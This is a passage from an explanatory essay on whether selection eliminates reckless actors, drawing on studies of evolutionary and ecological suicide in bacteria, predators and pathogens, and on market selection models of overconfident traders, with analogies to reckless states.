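| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.85 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 (selection stops) | 0.75 |
| 1 | not reached | 0.5 |
| above 1 | not reached | 0 |

When the effort reaches 1, half the original population remains and an animal that fights harder still gains. Selection therefore pushes the effort above 1, where the population cannot survive at any density.

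A sudden threshold leads to extinction only if selection pushes the trait across it. If the gain from extra fighting were only 1.5n, selection would stop at an effort of about 0.89, and the second population would survive too. Gyllenberg and Parvinen add that a mutant's success must depend on what the others do as well as on the state of the environment. In the example, an animal gains only by fighting harder than its neighbours.

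Parvinen and Dieckmann later avoided this last condition by removing the crowding term from their consumer model, so that a consumer's success depended only on its own harvesting and the average amount of food. Selection then favoured whichever consumer could live on the least food, which made consumers too efficient for their food supply. As harvesting intensified, the two populations began to swing between boom and bust, and at an intensity of about 0.224 the swings drove both extinct. The warning sign was this fluctuation, so someone watching for a steady decline would have missed the danger.

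A population can also evolve traits that make it vulnerable to another species. *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems* models a predator that evolves a broader diet until a species it both eats and competes with can invade. The predator undergoes no sudden change as its diet broadens, but it dies out once the other species arrives.

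### Bacteria that cheat

The soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* survives starvation by cooperating. When food runs out, tens of thousands of cells exchange chemical signals and gather into a mound called a fruiting body. A small minority become hardy spores, and many of the others die. Some mutants, which microbiologists call cheaters, fail to make the signals properly. In a group of their own they form few spores or none, but among normal cells they respond to their neighbours' signals and form more than their share.

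Fiegna and Velicer (2003), in *Competitive fates of bacterial social parasites*, followed mixtures of cheaters and cooperators through repeated famines. *MyxoEE-2*, a page from Velicer's laboratory, describes the design. Each of three genetically different cheaters started as 1 per cent of a population otherwise made up of cooperators. The populations then went through five cycles of growth in rich broth, each followed by five days of starvation.

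Some cheaters became common and persisted without much effect on the total population, while others persisted after causing a severe crash. In other mixtures the cheaters died out and the cooperators survived. At worst, the whole population went extinct.

This is evidence of selection for a suicidal trait. The cheaters began as a tiny minority and spread because they left more spores than their neighbours, and in some cases their spread destroyed the population. But the experimenters supplied the cheaters, so the results do not show how often such mutants arise and spread in nature. They also kept the cells well mixed, which gave every cheater access to cooperators.

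The advantage of cheating also depends on earlier conditions. In *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* (2024), Schaal, Manhes and Velicer varied how much food the bacteria had before they starved. Most cheaters that did well when food had been plentiful had a smaller advantage, or none, when it had been scarce.

Populations can collapse even without cheaters. In *Exploitative and Hierarchical Antagonism in a Cooperative Bacterium*, Fiegna and Velicer (2005) collected nine strains of *M. xanthus* from distant places, each of which formed spores well on its own. They starved the strains together in all 36 possible pairs. In most pairs, each strain harmed the other and total spore production fell, sometimes so far that the whole population died. The strains cooperated internally but harmed each other, much as Cooper warns that a civilization may be peaceful at home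 and hostile abroad.

### Bacteria that poison their surroundings

Ratzke, Denk and Gore (2018), in *Ecological suicide in microbes*, studied a more direct form of self-destruction. They grew a soil bacterium of the genus *Paenibacillus* in a medium containing 1 per cent glucose. The cells fed on the sugar and released acids that lowered the pH from neutral to about 4. They cannot survive at that acidity, and after 24 hours the researchers found none alive. When the researchers added enough buffer, a chemical that resists changes in acidity, the population survived.

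Slowing the bacteria down could also save them. They survived if they had less sugar, or if the researchers added moderate amounts of alcohol, salt or the antibiotic kanamycin. Large amounts of these additives killed them. With an intermediate amount of buffer, cultures that started with many cells died within a day, while those that started with few grew. This is the opposite of an Allee effect, in which populations do worse at low density.

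The experiment shows that a population can destroy itself, but not that selection favoured the fatal trait, though Ratzke and colleagues speculate that it did. A cell that uses sugar quickly may outgrow its slower neighbours, while all of them suffer equally from the acid. Testing this would require mixing fast and slow feeders to see whether the fast ones took over before the culture died. Restraint has evolved in some bacteria that face the same danger. Several species of *Burkholderia* detect how crowded they are and change their metabolism in time, and mutants that have lost this ability kill themselves.

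The same distinction matters when people apply these results to human societies. *Parallels and promising directions* (2018) suggests that agriculture, cities and modern warfare could plausibly lead to ecological suicide. But a society can also ruin its surroundings by mistake, without any competition that rewards the harmful practice. In that case, better information could be enough to stop it. If the society's rivals gain by continuing, it would also need some way to restrain them.

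### How often it happens in nature

Ratzke and colleagues looked for ecological suicide among 119 other soil bacteria. They tested 21 of the strains that changed the acidity of their medium most. Five died with little buffer but grew with plenty, four grew more slowly with little buffer, eleven did about the same in both, and one did better with little. Self-destruction is therefore fairly common among strains that strongly alter their surroundings, at least in a flask. The five that died are about 4 per cent of all 119 strains.

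Nobody has a comparable estimate for evolutionary suicide. Most species that have ever lived are extinct, and Parvinen (2005), in *Evolutionary suicide*, points out that biologists often blame environmental changes to which a species could not adapt. Some of those species may have evolved their way to extinction instead. To show this, researchers would need evidence that a trait spread because it benefited individuals, and that its spread then caused the extinction. But the populations no longer exist, and researchers can rarely tell one cause of extinction from another using fossils.

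The two causes can also act together. Cheaters barely affected the size of the yeast populations as long as conditions were good. But when the experimenters suddenly made conditions harsh, all the populations of pure cooperators survived and only one of six mixed populations did. Someone who saw only the extinctions would have blamed the harsh conditions and missed the cheaters' role.

Simple models probably exaggerate the danger. *A multi-scale eco-evolutionary model of cooperation*, published in 2020, models soil microbes that release enzymes to break down dead matter, which feeds their neighbours as well as themselves. In a single isolated site with a large population, microbes that make less enzyme always do better than the rest, so enzyme production declines until the whole population starves. Yet real soil is full of microbes that make such enzymes. The single site leaves out the division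 of real populations into many local groups, which can allow restraint to survive. Parvinen and Dieckmann add that harmful traits often directly disadvantage their bearers, though in their own model a consumer can harvest harder without any such disadvantage.

### Who survives a collapse

When members of a population depend on the same resource, its collapse is a catastrophe for all of them (q = 1), and selection has usually made the restrained members rare by then. Other species can also be the victims. *Coevolution of the reckless prey and the patient predator* (2021) describes "evolutionary murder", in which selection in a model of predators and prey drives only the predators extinct.

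The *Myxococcus* mixtures in which only the cheaters died out are closer to what the argument about reckless actors predicts. A likely reason is that cheaters need cooperators to form spores. After a crash, a few surviving cooperators can still form spores together, but a few surviving cheaters cannot. Reckless actors may eliminate themselves in this way when they live off others' restraint. Parvinen and Dieckmann's greedy consumers need no help from restrained ones, so a shortage of restrained consumers does not hold them back.

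A lineage can survive for reasons other than restraint. In one of the *Myxococcus* populations, a cheater mutated into a new cooperator, named Phoenix, that could form spores by itself and that its cheating parent strain could not exploit. Phoenix then displaced the original cooperators, so the population ended up cooperative but descended from cheaters.

Chance can also decide the outcome. *Revisiting implementation of multiple natural enemies in pest management* models two parasites that infect the same hosts and become steadily more virulent as they evolve together. Eventually one dies out, and random mutations determine which. The survivor then evolves back to lower virulence. An observer who arrived later might conclude that the parasite survived because it was fairly mild, although it became mild only after its rival died out.

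Populations with a protected reserve may avoid extinction without becoming any more restrained. *A Stochastic Adaptive Dynamics Model for Bacterial Populations* (2021) allows bacteria to pass traits directly to one another, so a trait can become dominant even if a population made up only of its carriers cannot sustain itself. The model also lets cells go dormant. Its populations sometimes nearly died out and then recovered, but the paper reports no cases of evolutionary suicide and conjectures that dormancy makes it impossible. If so, these populations can crash without going extinct, and a harmful trait can survive the crashes it causes.

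## Why some predators and pathogens stay restrained

In Parvinen and Dieckmann's model, consumers that harvest harder always outcompete their neighbours, and eventually the whole population starves. Yet many real predators have lived alongside their prey for a very long time, and some parasites spare hosts that closely related parasites kill. One explanation, which closely resembles the argument about reckless actors, is that greedy individuals outcompete those around them but then use up local resources and die out, while restrained ones elsewhere survive and spread.

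### The prudent predator

The ecologist Lawrence Slobodkin suggested in 1960 that predators evolve to be prudent. He had noticed that the share of energy passing from prey to predators in the wild was close to the maximum an experimenter could extract by harvesting small grazing animals in the laboratory. Predators seemed to manage their prey about as well as a careful farmer would. *Evolution of prudent predation in complex food webs* (Gutiérrez Al‐Khudhairy and Rossberg, 2022) defines a prudent predator as one that eats enough to sustain its population but not so much that it endangers that population's survival.

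The evolutionary biologists John Maynard Smith and Montgomery Slatkin objected in the 1970s that prudence could evolve only through selection between groups, which they thought unlikely. If one pike in a lake spares half the small fish, a greedier pike eats them and has more young. Gutiérrez Al‐Khudhairy and Rossberg consider the objection untenable today, partly because prudence has since evolved in various models where predators and prey live in separate patches.

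An essay on Read the Sequences, a website of Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings, gives figures that support the objection. In one simulation, individuals that made sacrifices for their group could persist in groups of 25. Selfish ones took over completely if the groups had 50 members, or if the loss of fitness from the sacrifice rose to 6 per cent. When the loss was above 10 per cent, restraint required groups of about five, which is implausible for foxes that share a hunting ground.

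However, if predators are not prudent, their coexistence with prey is hard to explain. In a standard model with one predator and one prey species, both populations hold steady only within a limited range of attack rates, which measure how fast a predator finds and catches prey. If predators spend a tenth of their time handling caught prey, the populations begin to swing between boom and bust once the attack rate exceeds 11 times the minimum the predator needs to survive. At much higher attack rates, the swings soon wipe out the prey and then the predator. Animals hunt and hide in so many ways that Gutiérrez Al‐Khudhairy and Rossberg would expect the balance between a predator's intake and its losses to vary by much more than a hundredfold, so luck alone cannot explain why so many pairs of species coexist.

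Studies of food webs indicate that the traits that determine which species can eat which change much more slowly in prey than in predators. This is evidence against the idea that prey might escape ruin by evolving faster than their predators, which rests on the fact that a rabbit that loses a chase dies, while a fox that loses one only misses a meal. Some ecologists think instead that physics and physiology limit attack rates. If they are right, predators that look restrained are unable to attack at more damaging rates, and their survival isn't evidence for or against selection for prudence.

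### Greedy strains die with their patch

The pike example assumes a single lake. If predators live in many separate patches, a greedy lineage may take over its patch, exhaust the prey and disappear. A lineage's long-run success depends on how many new patches it colonizes before it dies out in the old one. Gutiérrez Al‐Khudhairy and Rossberg write this number as L × b, where L is the average time a lineage lasts in a patch and b is the rate at which it successfully colonizes others.

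Suppose a greedy strain lasts two years in a patch and colonizes three others a year, while a restrained strain lasts ten years and colonizes one a year. The greedy strain founds six new patches from each patch it occupies, and the restrained strain founds ten. The greedy strain would still spread faster at first in an empty landscape, because it founds new patches sooner, but the restrained strain gains ground once free patches are scarce.

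This advantage disappears if greedy colonists often reach patches that restrained ones already occupy, because the greedy strain wins wherever the two meet. If greedy colonists invade each restrained patch more than about once every 15 years, the restrained strain founds fewer than six new patches before it loses the old one. The greedy strain also gains the patches it takes over, so in practice an even lower invasion rate would defeat restraint.

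*Evolution in spatial predator-prey models and the "prudent predator"* (Goodnight, Rauch and colleagues, 2008) reviews computer models in which predators or pathogens spread through space. Variants that exploit their prey too heavily keep arising and do well for a while, but they die out locally, which limits how heavily the whole population exploits its prey. In one of these models, from *Relationship between Measures of Fitness and Time Scale in Evolution* (Rauch, Sayama and Bar-Yam), the average number of offspring, a common measure of evolutionary success, failed to predict which type would last. An individual that exploits its prey heavily can have more children and grandchildren than its neighbours and still have no distant descendants, because its offspring inherit a depleted patch as well as its genes.

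Goodnight and colleagues go further and argue that neither group selection nor kin selection (selection through an individual's effects on its relatives) can describe this process. Gutiérrez Al‐Khudhairy and Rossberg treat the two as different mathematical methods that give the same results wherever both apply. Both sides accept that restraint evolves in the models, but they disagree about how to describe the models.

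### Viruses and bacteria in plastic wells

In 2006 a group led by the biologist Benjamin Kerr tested the idea with T4, a virus that infects the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. The bacteria and viruses lived in 96-well laboratory plates. Each well was a separate patch, and a virus that had killed all the bacteria in its well needed to reach another one. A robot carried small amounts of liquid only between neighbouring wells in one version of the experiment, and between any wells in the network in the other.

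Some viruses evolved to enter and burst their bacterial hosts quickly. They displaced slower viruses in any well they shared, but alone they produced fewer viruses than the slower type because they ran out of hosts too soon. The slower viruses came to dominate when migration between wells was local, and the faster ones when it was wide. The faster viruses evolved during the experiment, unlike the cheating strains of *Myxococcus*, which experimenters supplied in advance.

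Eshelman, Vouk and colleagues (2010), in *Unrestricted migration favours virulent pathogens in experimental metapopulations*, then found a genetic cause. Mutations at a single place in the virus's genome were enough to make it more competitive but less productive, and these mutations were more common under wide migration. Because so little genetic change separates the two types, a restrained population will keep producing less restrained mutants, and only the death of their patches limits their spread.

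Limited movement was not enough to produce restraint in a later experiment. Nahum, Harding and Kerr, in *Evolution of Restraint in a Structured Rock–Paper–Scissors Community*, used three strains of *E. coli*. One produces a toxin, one is sensitive to it, and one is resistant. The producer kills the sensitive strain, the sensitive strain outgrows the resistant one, and the resistant strain outgrows the producer.

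In such a community, a resistant strain that grows fast can bring about its own decline. It displaces producers, which allows sensitive cells to spread, and the sensitive cells then displace the resistant strain. Nahum and colleagues let the bacteria evolve under several conditions and then measured how well the resistant cells competed against their ancestor. The weakest competitors were resistant cells that had evolved with local migration and all three strains present. Resistant cells that had evolved with unrestricted migration or without the other two strains competed significantly better.

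The resistant strain living alone had the same local migration but no competitor that could benefit from its faster growth, so growing faster did not harm its patch. In a simulation that supported this explanation, Nahum and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the wells that contained only resistant cells. Those cells evolved faster growth because the fast growers no longer stayed near the competitors that their growth had allowed to spread.

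### Predators with many kinds of prey

Models of patches containing one predator and one prey species predict dramatic local booms and busts. Ecologists have found some real examples, but Gutiérrez Al‐Khudhairy and Rossberg consider them too rare to explain how predators and prey usually coexist. The essay on Read the Sequences argues against prudence among predators on the grounds that predator and prey populations "crash all the time". But predators can recover from a crash, so frequent crashes don't show whether greedy lineages eventually disappear.

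Most predators eat several kinds of prey, so wiping out one may not kill them off immediately. Gutiérrez Al‐Khudhairy and Rossberg simulated a patch that began with 20 prey species and 10 predators. New species kept arriving from elsewhere, and each new predator inherited its general attack rate, with a small mutation, from a predator already present. A very aggressive predator wiped out the prey it caught most easily and survived on the rest, but later changes in the community could then drive it extinct. Less aggressive predators lasted longer, and attack rates settled at a level where predators and prey could coexist without large population swings.

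If a disease kills a predator that has already destroyed its best prey, an observer will probably blame the disease. Gutiérrez Al‐Khudhairy and Rossberg think such depletion of prey may explain why some invasive species spread rapidly and then unexpectedly decline. Other causes could produce the same pattern, such as local enemies learning to attack the newcomer. In their model, mutations also lower the attack rate about four times as often as they raise it, which itself helps keep attack rates down.

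### Why a pathogen might spare its host

For a parasite, each host is a patch, and one that kills its host loses its home. The epidemiologists Roy Anderson and Robert May worked out in 1982 when this favours restraint. Virulence in their sense is the rate at which infected hosts die of the disease. The expected number of new infections that one infected host causes, when everyone else is still susceptible, is

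R₀ = β / (γ + μ + v)

where β is the rate at which an infected host infects others, γ is the rate of recovery, μ is the rate of natural death and v is virulence. The denominator is the total rate at which infections end, so R₀ is the rate of transmission multiplied by the average length of an infection. It has the same form as L × b for patches.

A parasite that multiplies faster inside its host often spreads more easily but also does more damage. This is the virulence–transmission tradeoff, and its shape determines which strain spreads best. If higher virulence did not come with easier transmission, R₀ would be highest at v = 0.

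Suppose recovery and natural death together end infections at a rate of 0.1 a day, and a host carrying a strain with a virulence of 0.1 a day infects 0.6 others a day. The table gives R₀ for this strain, a milder one and a deadlier one under three assumptions about transmission.

| Virulence per day | Share of infected hosts killed | Average infection | R₀ if four times the virulence doubles transmission | R₀ if transmission is proportional to virulence | R₀ if transmission does not depend on virulence |
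|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 20% | 8 days | 2.4 | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 5 days | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.4 | 80% | 2 days | 2.4 | 4.8 | 1.2 |

Under the first assumption, a strain of intermediate virulence does best. The deadliest strain spreads twice as fast as the intermediate one, but its infections last less than half as long. Under the second assumption, deadlier strains always do better, however short their infections become. An intermediate optimum therefore requires diminishing returns, meaning that each increase in virulence adds less to transmission than the one before.

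In this calculation, restraint can spread without group selection because a longer infection benefits the strain that causes it. This depends on each host carrying only one strain, so that a strain that kills its host bears the entire loss.

The strain with the highest R₀ also takes time to outcompete the others. When every host is susceptible, infections with the deadliest strain double about once a day under the first assumption, while those with the intermediate strain double every 1.7 days. Once only a third of hosts are susceptible, however, each infection with the intermediate strain still causes one new infection on average, while each infection with either of the other strains causes only 0.8. Selection can therefore favor higher virulence in a new epidemic than in a long-established disease.

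### The myxoma virus in Australia

Many doctors and biologists long believed that every disease eventually becomes mild, because a parasite gains nothing from a dead host. The myxoma virus seemed to confirm this. It comes from South America, where it does little harm to its natural host, a local rabbit species. In 1950, Australian scientists released it to control the European rabbits that were ruining the country's pastures. It causes myxomatosis in European rabbits, and at first the disease killed more than 99 per cent of those infected.

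The virologist Frank Fenner and his colleagues kept collecting wild strains and testing them on laboratory rabbits. Because these rabbits had no history of exposure to the disease, any change in the death rate came from the virus. Between 1952 and 1955, about 13 per cent of the strains were as deadly as the original, and just over half killed 70 to 95 per cent of the rabbits. From 1975 to 1981, two thirds of the strains were in this middle group and only 2 per cent were in the deadliest.

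Mosquitoes carry the virus on their mouthparts after feeding through sores on an infected rabbit's skin. The original strain killed rabbits in less than two weeks, which gave mosquitoes little time to pick it up. Rabbits infected with strains of intermediate virulence typically lived for 17 to 28 days. The mildest strains put less virus into the skin, and more rabbits recovered from them. Anderson and May used these data to show that the intermediate strains could produce the most new infections.

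The virus became less deadly, but it still killed at least 70 per cent of ordinary rabbits. Much of the fall in deaths in the wild came from rabbits becoming more resistant. After successive epidemics in one area, Fenner's colleagues tested young wild rabbits against a standard strain of the virus. It killed about 90 per cent of them at the start and about 25 per cent of those whose ancestors had lived through seven epidemics.

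Peter Kerr and colleagues reported in 2017 that strains of the virus collected in Australia in the 1990s were again extremely lethal to laboratory rabbits. Some killed in a new way, by causing an immune collapse that resembled septic shock. The researchers interpreted this as the next step in an arms race, in which the virus had responded to the rabbits' resistance by becoming better at suppressing their immune response.

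The earlier table shows how resistance can favour a deadlier virus. Suppose that, in resistant hosts, each strain behaves as if it had a quarter of its former virulence. The strain that used to kill 80 per cent of hosts now kills 50 per cent of resistant ones and, under the first assumption, spreads best. It would still kill 80 per cent of unprotected hosts. Restraint that evolves against one kind of opponent may therefore disappear when the opponent's defences improve.

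### Doubts about the tradeoff

In Anderson and May's formula, death cuts transmission short, but for some diseases it has little effect on transmission. Most people who died of COVID-19 did so two or more weeks after infection, when they had already done most of their spreading, so their deaths prevented little further transmission. Severe illness can also be an accident. Polio paralyses fewer than one in a hundred of the people it infects, after the virus gets into the nervous system. The paralysis doesn't help the virus spread, so the tradeoff doesn't predict it.

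When several strains infect the same host, a strain that multiplies slowly to keep the host alive leaves more of it for its competitors, as the restrained pike does in the lake. Vigneux, Bashey and colleagues write that biologists traditionally expected parasites sharing a host to be more restrained if they were close relatives, but have since revised this view. If parasites have to cooperate to exploit a host, relatives may do more damage, and unrelated parasites may do less if they spend their effort fighting one another.

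Evidence for the tradeoff is incomplete even where it should apply. A 2019 meta-analysis of 29 studies by Miguel Acevedo and colleagues found strong evidence that faster multiplication inside the host increases both virulence and transmission. It could not establish whether the gains in transmission diminish as multiplication speeds up, and it had too few data to test the direct relationship between virulence and transmission. Without diminishing gains, the formula does not predict an intermediate level of virulence.

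HIV is one of the better examples. People with more of the virus in their blood are more infectious but, without treatment, die sooner. Christophe Fraser and colleagues calculated in 2007 that people with intermediate amounts would infect the most others over the whole infection, and typical amounts were close to that level. Yet in 2022 Chris Wymant and colleagues described a variant that had spread for years in the Netherlands, despite good medical care there. It produced roughly four times as much virus in the blood and damaged the immune system about twice as fast. An intermediate optimum evidently does not stop more harmful strains from arising and becoming fairly common.

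### When restraint can spread

Restraint has an advantage only where the damage from overexploitation stays local. A parasite meets this condition when it is alone in its host, but not when it shares the host with others. *Fast-killing parasites can be favoured in spatially structured populations* describes an experiment with viruses that killed bacteria quickly but spread less well to new hosts, and others that killed slowly but spread better. Each well began with about a million viruses for every bacterium, so the viruses competed inside their hosts from the start, and dividing them among separate wells did not guarantee that the slow killers would win.

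Movement between patches also has to be limited. According to *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, a review of theory and experiments, most theoretical work predicts milder parasites where movement is restricted. Virulent strains soon infect everyone nearby, leaving most infected hosts with no one new to infect. If hosts travel widely, these strains keep reaching new hosts. *Effect of resistant compartment on pathogen strategy in partially migratory populations* reports a similar result for migrating animals, in which easier migration leads to more virulent pathogens.

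Differences between patches weaken the effect. *Metapopulation heterogeneities in host mobility, productivity, and immunocompetency always increase virulence* shows mathematically that random differences between local populations, such as in how much hosts move or how fast they breed, favour more virulent pathogens. *Limited role of spatial self-structuring in emergent trade-offs during pathogen evolution* models hosts and pathogens more realistically and finds that spatial structure has less influence than simpler models had suggested. States differ from one another, unlike the wells in Kerr's experiment, so the effect may be weaker among them.

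Finally, restrained types must be the ones that refill the empty patches, and it helps if they can keep greedy types out of the patches they hold. *Spatial Structure, Transmission Modes and the Evolution of Viral Exploitation Strategies* (Berngruber, Lion and Gandon, 2015) describes experiments with lambda, a virus that can lie dormant inside a bacterium and pass to its daughter cells. A dormant infection makes the cell immune to a virulent mutant of the same virus. When the bacteria stayed in place, the dormant virus outcompeted the mutant because it had immunized the cells around it. When the researchers mixed the bacteria, the mutant reached uninfected cells and outcompeted the dormant virus.

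Restrained viruses may even spread further by themselves. *Fitness benefits of low infectivity in a spatially structured population of bacteriophages* reports a mutation that makes a virus slower to attach to bacteria. On a plate of bacteria, the mutant virus produced larger clearings with more viruses in each, probably because less sticky viruses travel further before they attach. Restraint was an advantage in its own right here because the restrained viruses reached empty space first.

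Unlike reckless predators and pathogens, reckless states do not leave empty space for prudent ones when they ruin themselves, because their neighbours can divide their land and recruit their scientists. The neighbours that have grown fastest are best placed to do so, and these may well be reckless states that have not yet had their catastrophe.

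## Whether markets eliminate reckless traders and firms

A trader who misjudges a risk loses money to whoever took the other side of the bet, and if the trader goes bankrupt, a court divides what is left among the creditors. Markets therefore have a regular way to move resources from reckless actors to more careful ones. Economists have found that this works only under strict conditions.

### The market selection hypothesis

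Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that economists do not need to assume that businesspeople calculate well, because profitable firms survive and unprofitable ones disappear, whatever reasoning led to their decisions. Milton Friedman added in 1953 that firms that behave as if they were maximizing profits will prosper and expand, while others can survive only with outside resources. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley 2007) describes how other economists extended the argument to investors, reasoning that traders who forecast better would grow richer and that prices would increasingly reflect their forecasts. Economists now call this the market selection hypothesis. It implies that people who misjudge risk lose their money to people who do not.

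Alchian claimed less than some of his followers. He thought a firm only had to do better than its actual competitors to survive, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone loafs. So if every bank in a market is reckless, reckless banks can keep surviving.

Seeking profit can also shorten a firm's life. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, report a 1999 result by Dutta and Radner that a firm run to maximize the expected value of its dividends will almost surely fail eventually. Its owners withdraw any reserves above a certain level, and sooner or later a run of losses exhausts the rest. Other policies give a firm some chance of surviving forever, but its owners get less from it.

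### Two traders and a biased coin

Blume and Easley illustrate the hypothesis with a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Before each toss, traders can buy tickets that pay a dollar on heads and tickets that pay a dollar on tails. One trader knows the true odds, while the other overconfidently believes that the chance of heads is 80 per cent. Each spends all her money on tickets, dividing it between heads and tails in proportion to her own probabilities, which is the Kelly rule for this kind of bet.

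The price of a heads ticket settles at the average of the two traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth. If each trader starts with $50, a heads ticket costs 70 cents and a tails ticket costs 30 cents. After one toss, the traders have the following amounts.

| Result | Accurate trader | Overconfident trader |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | $42.86 | $57.14 |
| Tails | $66.67 | $33.33 |

The overconfident trader gains on the accurate one in six tosses out of ten. But each head cuts the ratio of her wealth to his by only a quarter, while each tail doubles it. After 60 heads and 40 tails, she is about 35,000 times as rich as he is, and a heads ticket costs almost exactly 60 cents.

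The overconfident trader in this example is never ruined, but he loses his share of the wealth because someone who knows better is always there to bet against him. Only a trader who was certain of heads, and so bought no tails tickets, could lose everything on a single toss.

If p is the true chance of heads and b is what a trader believes, the logarithm of his wealth falls behind that of an accurate rival by an average of

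D = p ln(p/b) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − b))

per toss. Statisticians call D the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler distance. The table shows how long a trader who starts level with an accurate rival typically takes to fall to a tenth of her wealth.

| Believed chance of heads (true chance 60%) | Tosses |
|---|---|
| 50% | 114 |
| 61% | about 11,000 |
| 70% | 102 |
| 80% | 22 |
| 90% | 7 |
| 100% | ruined by the first tail |

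A trader who thinks the coin is fair loses money almost as fast as one who thinks it lands heads 70 per cent of the time. Traders therefore lose by exaggerating a danger as well as by ignoring one. The money goes to whoever is closest to the truth, even if nobody is right. If one trader puts the chance of heads at 70 per cent and the only other trader puts it at 80, the trader who says 70 will take nearly all the money and the price will stay at about 70 cents.

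Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, and Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, proved much more general versions of this result. It holds when markets are complete (people can trade claims on every possible outcome), the economy's total resources stay within fixed limits, and all traders are equally patient. Under these conditions, how much traders dislike risk doesn't affect who survives.

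Patience matters because someone who spends less has more left to invest. Blume and Easley combine patience with accuracy in a survival index, ln β − D, where β is the fraction of wealth that a trader with these preferences reinvests each period. Any trader whose index is below the highest eventually loses their whole share. Suppose the accurate trader spends 5 per cent of her wealth between tosses, and a trader who puts the probability at 70 per cent spends 2 per cent. His index is higher, so he drives her out despite his mistake.

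A trader who learns by applying Bayes' rule to a list of possible biases will do well enough to survive if the true bias is on the list. Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025) show in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* that this result is fragile. If the true bias is missing, even if the list includes one very close to it, she loses her entire market share in the long run to a rival who simply shifts money towards whatever has been paying off. The same happens if she makes tiny random errors each time she updates. But the rival's cruder method loses to a Bayesian who makes neither mistake, even though its average performance approaches that of the best fixed strategy.

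### How long elimination takes in a market

Real investors cannot bet on thousands of identical tosses. Suppose two people invest in shares by the Kelly rule, and the first overestimates the average annual return by two percentage points. If annual returns have a standard deviation of 20 per cent, the first investor's wealth falls behind the second's at a typical rate of ½ × (2/20)², or half a per cent a year. At that rate, it takes about 140 years to fall to half the second's wealth and 460 to fall to a tenth. If the error is four points, falling to half still takes about 35 years.

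Hongjun Yan's *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) reached a similar conclusion with a model of a whole economy in which some investors misjudge its average growth. If everyone has the same preferences, the mistaken investors cannot survive in the long run, but with realistic numbers their elimination is "excessively slow". If preferences differ even slightly, an investor whose beliefs are persistently and substantially wrong can come to dominate.

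The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Dreamtime Finance* that the best long-run strategies have come nowhere near taking over, even after a century of large financial markets. He notes that the overall prices of shares and land swing without matching changes in the income they later produce. This evidence is indirect, since prices might also swing because people's willingness to bear risk changes for good reasons. Hanson thinks the main obstacle is that few funds are able or inclined to reinvest nearly all their gains, partly because many very long-term arrangements are not legally enforceable. If he is right, selection is slow because wealth rarely stays with one strategy long enough for that strategy to take over.

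Leonid Kogan and colleagues showed in 2006 that irrational traders can also influence prices long after they have lost most of their money, even when their share of total wealth is negligible. These traders have bet heavily on outcomes that others consider unlikely, and would own much of the wealth if those outcomes occurred. This changes what everyone pays now for assets that pay out in those outcomes.

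### When mistaken traders prosper

Bradford De Long and colleagues argued in 1991 that traders who underestimate risk can come to dominate a market, because they take on more risk and investors who bear risk earn a higher average return. Unlike the earlier theorems, their model assumes that trading does not affect prices, so accurate traders cannot push prices against the mistaken ones.

It also relies on having very many traders whose luck is independent. In a simplified version that Blume and Easley discuss, each trader bets on her own coin and a correct bet pays double. With the 60 per cent coin, an accurate trader in effect stakes 20 per cent of her wealth on each toss, while someone who believes the chance is 80 per cent stakes 60 per cent. The average wealth of overconfident traders grows by 12 per cent a toss, compared with 4 per cent for accurate traders, but a typical overconfident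 trader loses about 8 per cent a toss. Blume and Easley object that De Long and colleagues let the number of traders go to infinity first, whereas any finite group that overbets eventually falls behind.

They are right about the limit, but it can take a long time to reach. A thousand overconfident traders, each tossing a separate coin, would as a group keep pace with their 12 per cent average for roughly 40 tosses, and a million would do so for roughly 90. If each toss represents a year, the reckless group would stay ahead for the length of a career.

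A different exception arises when markets are incomplete and nobody can bet against a mistake. In another of Blume and Easley's examples, two people save by buying an asset that doubles their money each period. One knows this, and the other believes the asset will triple his money. The optimist saves more because of his error, and by the tenth period the accurate saver's share of their joint wealth has fallen from a half to less than 3 per cent. Blume and Easley admit that the example is contrived, but use it to show that accuracy helps a trader only if there is some way to profit from it.

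Survival also depends on investors' preferences. In the basic theory, one number determines both how much people dislike risk and how willing they are to postpone spending. Jaroslav Borovička separated the two in a 2020 paper and found that investors with wrong beliefs could survive alongside those with accurate beliefs, or even displace them. Some earn the extra return for bearing risk, and others save more because they overrate their own prospects. Economic growth can have a related effect. If total resources keep growing, people who are less bothered by uneven spending over time save more, which can make up for poor forecasts.

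Datta and Sethi (2023), in *The Dynamics of Leverage and the Belief Distribution of Wealth*, distinguish accurate beliefs from profitable ones. In their model, if investors are more willing to take risks than the growth-maximizing Kelly rule implies, wealth ends up with those who are too pessimistic; if they are more cautious, it ends up with those who are too optimistic. In both cases the mistaken belief offsets the risk preference, which can lead these investors to follow the Kelly rule. The market therefore rewards investors for how much risk they take, even if they misunderstand that risk.

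Traders who are extremely cautious about unknown odds do badly. Blume and Easley describe work by Scott Condie (2008) on traders who consider a range of probabilities possible and plan for the worst of them. If the economy as a whole is risky, these traders cannot survive against traders with accurate beliefs. They either refuse risks that others earn a return for bearing, or take them and behave as if their beliefs were too pessimistic. An actor who avoids a technology because nobody knows how dangerous it is resembles such a trader, and a market would not protect that actor.

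In several recent models, different types of investor can coexist. In work by Hirshleifer, Lo and Zhang (2023), investors more readily pass on ideas that have paid well, and different investment styles can persist together. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) finds that the survival of less rational traders depends on how they and more rational traders affect each other's returns, and on the difference in the trading frictions the two groups face. *An Evolutionary Analysis of Narrative Selection* (2025) finds that investors prone to extreme beliefs have an advantage when uncertainty is low, and those prone to milder beliefs have one when it is high. If that holds more widely, confident people will tend to accumulate in calm periods, before their confidence has been tested.

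### Booms, busts and common mistakes

In Datta and Sethi's model, the balance of wealth also shifts over time between optimists, who lend to risky borrowers, and pessimists, who keep their money in cash. In their worked example, the lenders begin with about 48 per cent of all wealth. Total wealth rises by 21 per cent if borrowers repay in full and falls by 24 per cent if they default, and the lenders take the entire gain or loss.

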